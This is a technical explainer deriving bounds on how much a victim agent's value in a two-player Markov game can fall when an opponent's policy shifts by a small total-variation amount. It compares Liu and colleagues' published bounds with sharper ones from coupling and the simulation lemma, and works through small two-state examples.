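# How much a small change in an opponent's policy can harm a victim in a Markov game

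## What counts as a small change in an opponent's policy?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting. The agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. A Markov game, which game theorists call a stochastic game, is the standard model for several such agents in one environment. Each agent's reward and the next state depend on the actions all the agents take at the same time. So an agent that has learned to do well with one partner, or against one competitor, may do badly when the other agent changes its behavior.

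Given a limit on how far one agent's action probabilities move, a family of inequalities limits how far another agent's surroundings and rewards can move as a result. These inequalities are of interest partly because of adversarial policies, which are attacks that beat a well-trained agent simply by controlling another player. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) states three of them: one for transitions, one for the states visited and one for value. Its setting has two agents, a victim whose reward is at stake and an opponent whose behaviour changes. The term "opponent" is used loosely, since the two may have started out cooperating, competing or something in between. Once an attacker takes over the opponent and aims to hurt the victim, the contest is zero-sum.

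### The game and the victim's value

A two-agent Markov game has a set of states and a set of actions for each agent. At each step, both agents see the current state s, then simultaneously choose their actions, a for the victim and b for the opponent. The next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, b), and the victim receives a reward r(s, a, b) between 0 and 1. The game is called "Markov" because these probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and actions.

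A policy assigns to every state a probability distribution over actions. Write π(a | s) for the victim's policy and μ(b | s) for the opponent's benign policy, the one it followed before anything changed. Both are stationary: the same state always brings the same probabilities. The victim's value is its expected discounted sum of rewards,

V(π, μ) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, shrinks the later ones. One way to read γ is as a chance of survival. Suppose the game ends after each step with probability 1 − γ; then V is the expected total reward before the end, and the game lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. That number is the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, though nothing special happens at step 100: the first hundred steps carry about 63 per cent of the total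 weight and everything later carries the rest. Since no step pays more than 1, the value never exceeds 1/(1 − γ).

The value has two arguments, and the second is easy to forget. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, illustrates this with a small zero-sum game. The game has two states, every action moves it to the other state, and γ is 0.9. In state 0 the players play matching pennies: the row player, here the victim, gains 1 if the two actions match and loses 1 if they differ. In state 1 the victim's first action gives it 0 or 3, and its second gives it 2 or −1, depending on whether the column player chooses its first or second action. (These payoffs fall outside the range from 0 to 1, which affects only the cap on the value.) In both states, the victim plays its first action with probability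 0.8 and the column player plays its first action with probability 0.25. The victim then averages −0.3 in state 0 and 1.75 in state 1, and its value from state 0 is 6.711.

If the column player instead always chooses its second action in state 0 and its first in state 1, the victim's averages drop to −0.6 and 0.4, and its value to −1.263. The victim's policy and the rules of the game are the same in both cases. As Garrido-Merchán notes, a value of this kind measures how a pair of policies did against each other and doesn't measure either one separately.

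### A changed opponent is a changed environment

To see where a loss of value comes from, it helps to know where the game spends its time. The state-visitation distribution gives the discounted share of time in each state:

d(s) = (1 − γ) × [ Pr(s₀ = s) + γ Pr(s₁ = s) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s) + … ].

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015), a widely used source for results of this type, leaves it out, so its visitation frequencies add up to the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99, a bound on one version differs from a bound on the other by a factor of 100.

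With the normalised version, the value is the effective horizon times an average of rewards:

V(π, μ) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ d(s) r̄(s),

where r̄(s) is the victim's mean reward in state s under the two policies. (One line in the appendix of Liu and colleagues drops the factor 1/(1 − γ); the next line restores it.) In Garrido-Merchán's game the play alternates between the states, so from state 0 the shares are 0.526 and 0.474. The weighted average of −0.3 and 1.75 is then 0.671, and ten times that is the 6.71 found above. The formula also separates the two ways in which an opponent can do damage. It can lower what the victim earns in a given state, or it can push the game towards states where there is little to earn. In the alternating game only the lower earnings matter, because no action has any influence on where the game goes next.

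The victim never deals with the opponent's policy directly. It picks an action and sees what happens, and what happens already has the opponent's choice averaged into it. The induced transitions are the next-state probabilities that result:

P_μ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b μ(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b).

Liu and colleagues call these the marginalized transition dynamics. Averaging r(s, a, b) over the opponent's actions in the same way gives an induced reward. For example, if cross traffic at a junction gives way nine times in ten, then "move off" is an action that works with probability 0.9 for a driver waiting there. It makes no difference to that driver whether the failures come from stubborn drivers or a faulty barrier.

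Garrido-Merchán states the general fact that if the opponent's policy is stationary and fixed, the victim faces an ordinary Markov decision process, the single-agent model with states, actions, transitions, rewards and a discount factor. The best policy in that process is the victim's best response to that opponent. Replacing μ with another policy μ′ therefore changes the transitions and rewards in the victim's environment, even though the rule P stays the same. Single-agent theory about small changes in an environment applies directly.

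That result assumes a stationary opponent. If the opponent has a finite memory, the reduction still works once the memory is included in the state, but if the victim cannot see the memory, it faces a partially observable process, which is a harder problem. If the opponent keeps learning, the induced transitions change during play, so there is no single process to analyse. The inequalities compare two fixed opponent policies, one before the change and one after it.

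### Total variation, state by state

"A little" needs a measure. The usual one is the total variation distance, which for a given state s is

D(s) = ½ Σ_b | μ(b | s) − μ′(b | s) |.

D ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no action in common. The sum is halved because probability that leaves one action must go to another, so the plain sum counts every shift twice. If an opponent moves from a 50/50 choice to 60/40, it shifts a tenth of its probability, so D is 0.1 and the plain sum, known as the L1 distance, is 0.2. Authors switch between the two, often within one paper, and a stray factor of 2 is the most common reason two versions of the same bound disagree.

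Schulman and colleagues describe the same quantity another way. If two distributions over actions are at total variation distance 0.1, an action can be drawn from each in such a way that the two match nine times in ten. So a changed opponent at that distance can be pictured as one that does what the benign opponent would have done, except in a tenth of cases.

The policy change ε is the largest value of D(s) over all states. In Garrido-Merchán's game, the column player's switch changes its policy by 0.25 in state 0 and by 0.75 in state 1, so ε is 0.75. An opponent that reverses its behaviour in one state has ε = 1, even if the game almost never reaches that state. Because ε is a maximum, a small ε limits the change in every state, including states that only the changed opponent would bring about. Schulman and colleagues prove their guarantee with a maximum over states, but that would require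 one constraint per state in practice. Their algorithm instead limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a related measure, over visited states, which allows a large change in some states if the change elsewhere is small.

Total variation also ignores how similar two actions are. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) explains distances between distributions through the work of moving a pile of sand. In that picture, total variation is the share of the sand that moves, regardless of how far. This gives odd results for actions such as steering angles or motor forces. If an opposing robot that used to push with a fixed force now pushes 1 per cent harder at every step, it never repeats its old action, so its policy has moved by the full distance of 1. If the robot instead did the worst thing it could at one step in a hundred and otherwise behaved as before,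 its policy would have moved by only 0.01.

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) treats occasional and constant disturbances as separate problems. In the first model, an adversary's action replaces the agent's with a fixed probability at each step, which the paper compares to a sudden push. In the second, the adversary adds a bounded disturbance to every action, like a constant force. A limit on total variation describes the first kind of disturbance well but the second poorly.

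### An attacker with partial control

Liu and colleagues take the replacement model and apply it to the other agent. In Tessler and colleagues' version the agent whose actions are overridden is also the one that suffers; here the attacker overrides the opponent, and the victim is someone else. The story behind it is a hijacking that meets resistance. At each step the attacker chooses the opponent's action with probability β, and otherwise the benign policy chooses as usual. If σ is the policy that the attacker would like to run, the opponent's actual behaviour is the mixture

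μ′(b | s) = (1 − β) μ(b | s) + β σ(b | s).

The probability β is the attack budget. At β = 1 the attacker has full control, as in earlier work on adversarial policies, and at β = 0 there is no attack. Liu and colleagues use one symbol for both the budget and the limit on the policy change. This report uses β for the budget and ε for the limit, which makes the relation between them easier to see.

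The budget determines how many turns the hijacker gets, but the hijacker cannot choose when they come. This restriction matters because a hijacker that could save its turns for the one state where they do most harm would have full control in that state. The policy change could then be as large as 1, however few turns the hijacker used overall.

That mixing keeps the policy change within the budget takes one line. Subtract μ from both sides of the formula and the difference is β(σ − μ), so in every state

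distance between μ′ and μ = β × (distance between σ and μ) ≤ β.

The two sides are equal only where σ never plays an action that μ might play. Elsewhere, part of the budget has no effect, because the attacker sometimes plays actions that the benign policy would have played anyway.

Mixing cannot reach every policy within the same total variation limit, because the attacker wastes some of its turns on actions the benign policy would have chosen itself. For example, a benign opponent might go left or right with probability 0.5 each, while an attacker with a budget of 0.1 always goes left. In half of the attacker's turns, the benign policy would have gone left anyway, so mixing raises the probability of left only to 0.55. A total variation limit of 0.1 allows 0.6. To reach 0.6, the attacker would need to know which action the benign policy was about to take and step in only when it was about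 to go right.

Mixing preserves at least a fraction 1 − β of each action's benign probability, so μ′(b | s) ≥ (1 − β) μ(b | s) for every action. The attacker can reach any policy that meets this condition, because solving the mixing formula for σ gives a valid probability distribution. The total variation limit has a weaker floor, max(μ(b | s) − ε, 0). When β = ε = 0.1, the floors are as follows.

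| Benign probability of an action | Lowest it can go by mixing | Lowest it can go under the total variation limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The top row is the most worrying because it allows a policy to drop an action entirely. If a partner sends a warning signal in one step out of twenty, a total variation limit of 0.1 permits a changed partner that never sends it. A partial-control attacker with the same budget can hardly reduce the signal, and would need β = 1 to eliminate it. Similarly, the column player in Garrido-Merchán's game drops an action in state 0 that it used to play a quarter of the time. This change is a distance of 0.25, but no mixture with β < 1 can produce it.

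Statisticians have known this distinction since the 1960s, as two models of contaminated data. Mixing is Huber contamination, in which a fraction of the sample comes from another source. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, note that total variation contamination is strictly stronger at the same level. They also prove that if the Huber level is doubled, the two models require the same number of samples to tell two hypotheses apart, to within a constant factor. Doubling happens to work for the 50/50 opponent too, since a mixing budget of 0.2 reaches 60/40. But their theorem is about the difficulty of a test, and it doesn't imply that mixing with twice the budget reaches every policy within the total variation limit. For example, it doesn't reach the silenced warning.

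Liu and colleagues' bounds on value and on visited states assume only that the total variation distance is within the limit, so they hold for every mixture with that budget and for many policies that no mixture can produce. Schulman and colleagues had already generalized a single-agent result in the same way. They report that a 2002 guarantee by Kakade and Langford covered only mixtures of an old and a new policy, and they extended it to any new policy within a total variation limit because training rarely produces mixtures. However, the worst policy within the limit may be one that a partial-control attacker cannot run, so a bound that is exact for the limit can overstate what such an attacker can do.

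### A two-state example

When the benign policy plays one action with certainty, mixing with a budget of 0.1 allows exactly the same policies as a total variation limit of 0.1, as the bottom row of the table shows. The benign policy in the following game is of this kind. The game has two states, working and failed, and starts in the working state. The opponent has two actions, benign and harmful, and the victim's action has no effect. The discount factor is 0.99.

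| State | Opponent's action | Victim's reward | Next state, version A | Next state, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Benign | 1 | Working | Working |
| Working | Harmful | 0 | Failed | Failed |
| Failed | Either | 0 | Failed | Working with probability 0.5, otherwise failed |

In version A a failure is permanent. In version B it is repaired with probability 0.5 at each step in the failed state, so a failure leads to two steps of lost reward on average, in addition to the reward lost at the moment of the harmful action.

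The benign opponent never plays the harmful action, so the game stays in the working state forever. The victim earns 1 at every step, and its value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, the maximum for any victim at this discount factor. An attacker with budget β that always picks the harmful action makes this opponent play it with probability β at each step, so the policy change ε is exactly β.

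## How does the change spread to transitions and to the states visited?

An opponent can affect the next state only through the action it picks. Once the state s, the victim's action a and the opponent's action b are given, the rule P(s′ | s, a, b) fixes the chances of what comes next, and the rule is the same before and after the opponent changes. Liu and colleagues build their one-step result (Proposition 3.3) on this fact. For every state s and every victim action a,

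distance between P_μ′(· | s, a) and P_μ(· | s, a) ≤ D(s) ≤ ε,

where both distances are total variation distances. The victim's induced transitions never move further than the opponent's policy does.

Information theorists call a fixed rule that turns one random quantity into another a channel. Here the opponent's action goes in and the next state comes out. By the data-processing inequality, feeding two distributions through the same channel cannot make them easier to tell apart. Liu and colleagues cite the inequality without proving it, but for total variation the proof fits on one line:

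½ Σ_s′ | Σ_b [μ′(b | s) − μ(b | s)] P(s′ | s, a, b) | ≤ ½ Σ_b | μ′(b | s) − μ(b | s) | Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a, b) = D(s).

The left side is the distance between the two sets of induced transitions. The inequality holds because the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. The last sum over s′ equals 1 because it adds the probabilities of every possible next state.

Liu and colleagues state the result for every f-divergence, a family of measures of the form

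D_f(p ‖ q) = Σ q f(p/q), with f convex and f(1) = 0.

D_f is the total variation when f(x) = ½|x − 1| and the Kullback–Leibler divergence when f(x) = x log x. The proof for general f uses the ratio of a next state's new probability to its old one. This ratio is a weighted average of the ratios μ′(b | s)/μ(b | s), where the weight on each action b is the probability that b led to that next state under the benign policy. Because f is convex, its value at an average is at most the average of its values, so D_f between the next-state distributions is at most D_f between the action distributions.

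This generality is sometimes of little use. In the two-state game, the benign opponent never plays the harmful action, so the ratio for that action has a zero denominator, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the changed policy from the benign one is infinite for any ε above 0. In the opposite order, the divergence is about 0.01 at ε = 0.01. Total variation is always finite and is sufficient for the rest of the argument.

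### When the transitions barely move

In the working state of the two-state game, the opponent's two actions lead with certainty to different states. Shifting the policy by ε therefore shifts the next-state distribution by ε, and the one-step result holds with equality. In version A's failed state, the opponent's action doesn't affect the next state, so the induced transitions don't change.

Most games lie between these extremes. *Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) describes a quantity called influence, which compares the next-state distributions that follow two different actions of the other agent. It runs from 0 to 1. If I is the largest total variation distance between any two such distributions in state s, for a given victim action, then the one-step result sharpens to

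distance between the induced transitions ≤ I × D(s).

A policy change moves a share D(s) of the probability from some actions to others, and each unit moved changes the next-state distribution by at most I. The victim's transitions therefore change by at most I × D(s). Suppose a harmful action only raises the chance of failure from 2 to 5 per cent. Then I is 0.03, and an opponent that moves a tenth of its probability changes the victim's transitions by at most 0.003.

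In *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes*, Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues (2019) instead define influence over whole policies, as the largest possible ratio of the change in transitions to the change in policy. This influence also lies between 0 and 1. When it is 0, the other agent can change the rewards but not the transitions, as in Garrido-Merchán's alternating game.

This special case is much easier to learn in. Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues (2022), in *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games*, study agents that all learn with the same algorithm over T episodes. Each agent's regret, its total shortfall against what it could have done with hindsight, grows roughly as T^(3/4) at most when agents affect one another's transitions. When they affect only one another's losses, the guarantee improves to the logarithm of T. (Both guarantees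 assume that the agents get exact feedback on the long-run value of their actions.)

Even when the opponent's influence is high, a particular change in its policy may have no effect. Suppose the opponent in version A has a second harmful action with the same effect as the first. If it plays one of them in a tenth of its steps and then switches to the other in those steps, its policy changes by 0.1 but the game runs exactly as before. Influence measures how much the opponent could change the transitions, so the one-step result is only an upper bound on the actual change.

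### Adding up the steps

Small shifts at each step can still add up to a large change in where the game is after a hundred steps. To track this, we also average over the victim's action. Let M(s′, s) be the probability that the game moves from s to s′ when the victim plays π and the opponent plays μ, and let M′(s′, s) be the same probability when the opponent plays μ′. Column s of each matrix is the distribution of the next state from s. Because the victim's policy is the same in both cases, the one-step result still applies, so each column of M differs from the same column of M′ by at most ε in total variation, or 2ε in L1 distance.

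Let ρ be the distribution of the starting state. The state-visitation distribution d then satisfies

d = (1 − γ) ρ + γ M d.

A share 1 − γ of the discounted time belongs to the first step, and the remaining γ is the same distribution moved one step along. Solving for d gives

d = (1 − γ)(I − γM)⁻¹ ρ,

where I is now the identity matrix. The inverse is the sum I + γM + γ²M² + …, which adds up everywhere the game goes, with later steps discounted. A matrix like M moves probability around without creating any, so it cannot increase the L1 size of a vector. The successive terms of the sum therefore multiply that size by at most 1, γ, γ² and so on, which makes at most 1/(1 − γ) altogether. (The appendix of Liu and colleagues prints this series without its first term. The total they give, 1/(1 − γ), is right only with that term included.)

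The changed opponent gives d′, which satisfies the same equation with M′ in place of M. Subtract one equation from the other and rearrange:

d′ − d = γ (I − γM′)⁻¹ (M′ − M) d.

This is an exact identity, and it is easiest to read from right to left. The vector d is where the benign game spends its time. Multiplying by M′ − M gives the probability that a single step under the new opponent puts in the wrong place, which has L1 size at most 2ε. The inverse then follows the consequences of that error through all later steps, multiplying its size by at most the effective horizon. The factor γ is there because neither opponent has acted when the game starts, so the first state is never in the wrong place. Multiplied together, these limits give Proposition 3.2 of Liu and colleagues:

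L1 distance between d′ and d ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

Liu and colleagues derive it by subtracting the two matrix inverses. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026), a single-agent paper, instead substitutes into the equation for d, which requires no inverse.

The identity also contains d, so errors count only in proportion to how often the game visits the states where they occur. Replacing every state's change with the maximum ε loses this weighting. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) instead averages the policy change over states, and *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) does the same for a Markov game in which one player's policy changes.

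### How a distance of 2 becomes a bound of 20

Call the result above the linear bound, since it grows in proportion to ε. In version A with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 it comes to

2 × 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 1.98.

At ε = 0.1 the linear bound is 19.8, but the L1 distance between two probability distributions is never more than 2, so the bound gives no information. The same is true whenever γε ≥ 1 − γ, which at this discount factor happens once the opponent changes about one action in a hundred.

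Another proof of the same inequality shows the problem more clearly. *FR-LUX* (2025), a paper on portfolio management, follows the two state distributions one step at a time. Each step adds at most 2ε to the L1 distance between them, so after t steps the distance is at most 2tε. Averaging over t with the discount weights gives 2γε/(1 − γ) again. But the L1 distance between two distributions can't exceed 2, while 2tε grows without limit. With ε = 0.01, it reaches 2 at step 100 and 6 at step 300, because the bound can count the same misplaced probability more than once.

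Games of fixed length have the same problem. Erez and colleagues bound the change in state visits over H steps by H² times the change in transitions. The visits add up to H, so two sets of visits can differ by at most 2H. With H = 100 and a policy change of 0.01, the transitions change by at most 0.02 in L1 distance. The bound is then 200, which is the largest difference possible.

Version A shows where the matrix proof gives too large a bound. The error made in one step puts slightly too much probability on the failed state and too little, by the same amount, on the working state. The proof allows the inverse to multiply this error by the full horizon of 100, but the true factor is 50.25. The missing probability would not have stayed in the working state, because the changed opponent would soon have caused a failure anyway. It would have spent 49.75 of its 100 discounted steps in the failed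 state. The excess probability also spends those steps there, so they cancel, leaving 50.25. A bound on the size of the inverse doesn't include this cancellation.

### Two runs with the same luck

A better bound comes from tracking how long two runs of the game can stay identical, one with the benign opponent and one with the changed opponent. Both runs start in the same state. While their states match, the victim takes the same action in both, which is allowed because its policy hasn't changed. The two opponents' actions are drawn jointly so that they agree as often as possible, with probability 1 − D(s), which is at least 1 − ε. If the actions agree, both runs move to the same next state.

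This construction is called a coupling. Each run on its own has the same distribution as an ordinary run of its game, because the coupling only changes how the two runs are correlated. Runs that have been identical so far stay identical at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε, so they are still identical after t steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^t. The total variation distance between the two state distributions is at most the probability that the states differ, which is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^t. The L1 distance is twice the total variation distance, so at step t it is at most 2[1 − (1 − ε)^t]. With ε = 0.01, this bound is 1.27 at step 100 and 1.90 at step 300, and it approaches but never exceeds 2.

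It remains to average over time with the discount weights:

L1 distance between d′ and d ≤ (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t × 2[1 − (1 − ε)^t]

= 2 − 2(1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

= 2γε/(1 − γ + γε).

This bound differs from the linear bound only by the extra γε in the denominator, which keeps the fraction γε/(1 − γ + γε) below 1 and therefore the bound below 2.

The fraction γε/(1 − γ + γε) has a simple meaning if we treat the discount factor as a survival probability, so that the game ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. The state-visitation distribution is then the distribution of the state in which the game ends. If the two runs diverge with probability exactly ε whenever the game continues, the fraction is the probability that they diverge before the game ends. A longer horizon increases this probability because it gives the runs more time to diverge.

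The core of this argument comes from Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. The simulation lemma is a standard result in reinforcement learning about a different problem, namely how wrong an agent's estimate of a policy's value can be if its model of the environment is slightly wrong. Lobel and Parr track the overlap between the true and the predicted state distributions, which is the sum, over states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. Overlap is 1 minus half the L1 distance. They prove that if the model's transitions are wrong by at most ε_T in L1 distance, each step keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap. (One line of their recursion has a maximum over states where the argument needs a minimum, but the conclusion is unaffected.)

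For a changed opponent, the one-step result gives ε_T = 2ε, so at least (1 − ε)^t of the overlap remains after t steps, the same bound as the coupling gives. Lobel and Parr go directly from the overlap to a bound on value and don't discuss opponents. The extension to a changed opponent and the resulting bound on visited states are derived here.

Parts of the method are older. *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) uses a result from Schulman and colleagues, which links total variation to the chance that two policies pick the same action, to bound the difference between state distributions in fixed-length tasks. Lobel and Parr note that a 2016 paper by Jiang, Singh and Tewari handles compounding errors in a similar way.

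### What one harmful action in a hundred does

With the benign opponent, version A stays in the working state for ever, so d puts everything on working. With ε = 0.01, the changed opponent leaves the game still working at step t with probability 0.99^t. The discounted share of time in the working state is then

0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 0.01/0.0199 = 0.5025,

and the failed state gets the other 0.4975. Working has lost 0.4975 and failed has gained it, so the true L1 distance is 0.995. The sharp bound, 2 × 0.0099/0.0199, is 0.995 as well.

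The distance in version A equals the sharp bound for any ε and γ, not just for these numbers. The two runs separate when the changed opponent plays the harmful action and never meet again, so every inequality in the coupling argument is an equality. So no smaller bound that uses only ε and γ can hold for every game. Lobel and Parr prove that their value bound is exact with a pair of two-state models built in the same way, where one model moves some probability to a state with no reward.

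The table compares the two bounds at γ = 0.99. The right-hand column is also the true distance in version A.

| Policy change ε | Linear bound | Sharp bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.198 | 0.180 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 19.8 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 198 | 1.98 |

The distance stays below 2 even if the opponent's policy changes completely, because both games start in the same state, which carries 1 per cent of the weight.

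For very small changes the linear bound is nearly as good, and no bound proportional to ε could be lower. This may explain why descriptions of Lobel and Parr's work differ. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites them as showing that the standard bounds' dependence on the horizon and the error is structurally tight, while Lobel and Parr themselves call the existing bounds "quite loose". Both descriptions can be defended, the first in the limit of tiny errors and the second at the long horizons and moderate errors common in practice.

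Even the sharp bound allows a large shift at long horizons. In version A, an opponent that changes its action in one step out of a hundred sends the game to a state it would never have visited, and keeps it there for half of the discounted time. At γ = 0.99, the sharp bound guarantees that no more than a tenth of the discounted time shifts to other states only if ε is at most about 0.0011, or one changed action in roughly 890.

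That guarantee has to cover games in which a single deviation is permanent. The coupling argument treats two runs as different from the moment they diverge, even if they later reach the same state. In version B, the runs often return to the same state because a repair puts the failed run back in the working state, where the benign run has stayed.

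## How much value can the victim lose?

A loss of value can come from lower rewards or from a shift towards poorer states. Write r̄(s) for the victim's mean reward in state s under the benign opponent and r̄′(s) for its mean reward under the changed one. The loss then splits into two sums:

V(π, μ) − V(π, μ′) = 1/(1 − γ) × { Σₛ d(s) [r̄(s) − r̄′(s)] + Σₛ [d(s) − d′(s)] r̄′(s) }.

The first sum keeps the visits as they were and changes the rewards. The second keeps the new rewards and changes the visits.

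Liu and colleagues bound each sum separately. In any state, the opponent's action probabilities change by at most 2ε in L1 distance, and no reward exceeds 1, so the first sum is at most 2ε. The state visits change by at most 2γε/(1 − γ) in L1 distance, as the previous section showed, so the second sum is at most that. Together they come to

2ε + 2γε/(1 − γ) = 2ε/(1 − γ),

and the factor in front of the braces turns this into Proposition 3.1:

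| V(π, μ) − V(π, μ′) | ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)².

In Version A of the two-state game, where failures are permanent, the second sum is much larger than the first. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the first sum is 0.01, because the harmful action makes the victim lose its reward in one working step out of a hundred. The second sum is 0.4925, because the game now spends almost half of its discounted time in the failed state. Multiplying each sum by the horizon of 100 gives a loss of 1 from the changed rewards and 49.25 from the changed visits, so the victim loses 50.25 of its original value of 100. The bound in Proposition 3.1 is 200, twice the victim's original value.

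### An avoidable factor of 2

Part of that gap arises because the L1 distance counts each shift of probability twice. If an opponent moves 1 per cent of its probability from an action that gives the victim a reward of 1 to an action that gives 0, the L1 distance is 0.02, but the victim's mean reward falls by only 0.01.

The remedy is to subtract ½ from every reward before multiplying. This doesn't affect the difference, since the changes in probability add up to zero, and it leaves rewards between −½ and ½. (Lobel and Parr use the same device on values instead of rewards, in an appendix that reproduces the usual proof of the simulation lemma.) Both sums in the split are then half as large, and

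loss ≤ ε/(1 − γ)².

### Why the horizon counts twice

The denominator contains a square because the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), affects the loss twice. If the opponent deviates from its benign behaviour with probability ε at every step, the expected discounted number of deviations is ε/(1 − γ), which is larger in a longer game because there are more steps at which to deviate. Each deviation can also make the victim lose all the value it would have earned afterwards, which is up to 1/(1 − γ).

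With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the expected number of deviations is one, and each can reduce the victim's value by up to 100 points. The victim in Version A loses only about half as much as the product of these two numbers, because a second harmful action does no further damage once the game has failed, while the product still includes the full loss for it.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, which bounds the error in value from a slightly wrong model, also applies to a changed opponent. Kearns and Singh proved the first version in 2002, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. They wanted an agent to explore an unknown environment and recognize when its estimates were good enough to plan with. In their version, if every transition probability and every reward in the model is within a small enough α of the truth, the value of every policy in the model is within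 a chosen accuracy of its true value.

How small α must be depends on the number of states, because small errors in many entries can add up. In the lemma, α is proportional to the square of the allowed error and inversely proportional to the square of the number of states. This is enough to show that the number of steps an agent needs grows only polynomially, but it would be of little use for an opponent in a game with millions of states.

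Later authors replaced the limit on each entry with a limit on the L1 distance between whole next-state distributions, a change that Lobel and Parr trace to a 2003 paper by Kakade, Kearns and Langford. In this form, if the rewards are wrong by at most ε_R and the transitions by at most ε_T in L1 distance, then

error in value ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

When the opponent's policy changes, ε_R is ε and ε_T is 2ε. The right-hand side becomes ε/(1 − γ) + γε/(1 − γ)², which simplifies to ε/(1 − γ)². So the standard lemma gives a bound half as large as the published one.

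It also gives the best bound proportional to ε. Lobel and Parr show that their exact result reduces to the standard lemma when both errors are close to zero, so no smaller multiple of ε would hold. Most people still use the proportional form. Two papers from May 2026, *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* and *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, present it as the standard result.

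### The exact worst case

Lobel and Parr's own bound is

error in value ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

They reach it through the overlap between the true and predicted state distributions. On the overlap, the rewards differ by at most ε_R. On the rest, the loss is at most 1 per step. With ε_R = ε and ε_T = 2ε, the two fractions combine into

loss ≤ ε / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)].

The formula above also follows from the two coupled runs of the previous section. At step t, the victim receives the same reward in both runs if the opponents' actions have agreed at every step up to and including t. The actions all agree with probability at least (1 − ε)^(t+1), and otherwise the rewards differ by at most 1. Summing γ^t [1 − (1 − ε)^(t+1)] over all steps gives the formula.

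A reader might hope for something smaller still. Lobel and Parr let the errors in rewards and in transitions be as bad as possible independently of each other, whereas here both come from the same change in the opponent's action. Version A rules this out. Its changed opponent leaves the victim with

(1 − ε)/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

which at ε = 0.01 is 0.99/0.0199, or 49.75. The loss of 50.25 is exactly what the formula gives, and the two agree for every ε and γ. Version A's benign opponent always plays the same action, so a partial-control attacker with a budget of ε can run this attack. The bound is therefore exact for such attackers as well as for the wider class of changes within the total variation limit.

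Dividing the bound by the maximum value gives the largest share of value that the victim can lose, ε/(1 − γ + γε). Suppose again that the game ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. Then this share is the probability that an attacker with budget ε gets at least one turn before the game ends. In the worst game, a single attacker turn at any time is enough to make the victim lose all reward from then on. At ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the share is 50.25 per cent.

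The table gives the three bounds at γ = 0.99, where the victim's value is at most 100.

| Policy change ε | Published bound, 2ε/(1 − γ)² | Best linear bound, ε/(1 − γ)² | Sharp bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 0.005 | 100 | 50 | 33.4 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 100 | 50.3 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 91.7 |
| 0.3 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 97.7 |

The published bound is vacuous for ε ≥ (1 − γ)/2 = 0.005, and the best linear bound is vacuous for ε ≥ 0.01. The sharp bound reaches 100 only at ε = 1.

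How much the improvement matters depends on the guarantee someone wants. To limit the loss to 10 points, the published bound requires ε to be at most 0.0005, or one changed action in 2,000. The sharp bound allows about one in 900, a little over twice as many, and most of that gain comes from the factor of 2. To limit the loss to 50 points, the sharp bound allows ε up to 0.0099, nearly four times the 0.0025 allowed by the published bound. At ε = 0.3, the sharp bound is 60 times smaller than the published one but still almost useless, since the victim may lose 97.7 points out of 100.

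The victim's possible loss depends as much on the horizon as on the size of the policy change. An opponent that changes one action in a hundred can reduce the victim's value by at most 9 per cent of the maximum when the discount factor γ is 0.9, 50 per cent when it is 0.99 and 91 per cent when it is 0.999.

This qualifies a conclusion that Liu and colleagues draw from Proposition 3.1. They argue that the attacker needs a sufficiently large budget to do significant damage, whereas a tiny perturbation can completely change the output of an image classifier or other supervised model. They add that the bound may be loose when γ is close to 1 and that a longer horizon gives the attacker more power. The loss does shrink to zero as ε does, but in the worst game at γ = 0.99, a budget of 1 per cent is enough to take half of the value, so the contrast with supervised learning is weaker than it first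 appears.

### One per cent of the steps or one per cent of the games?

Liu and colleagues' attacker gets a fresh chance to take control at every step. Suppose instead that chance decides once, before the game starts. With probability ε the attacker runs its policy σ for the whole game, and otherwise the opponent is benign throughout. The victim's expected value is then a weighted average of its values in the two kinds of game, so

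loss = ε [V(π, μ) − V(π, σ)] ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

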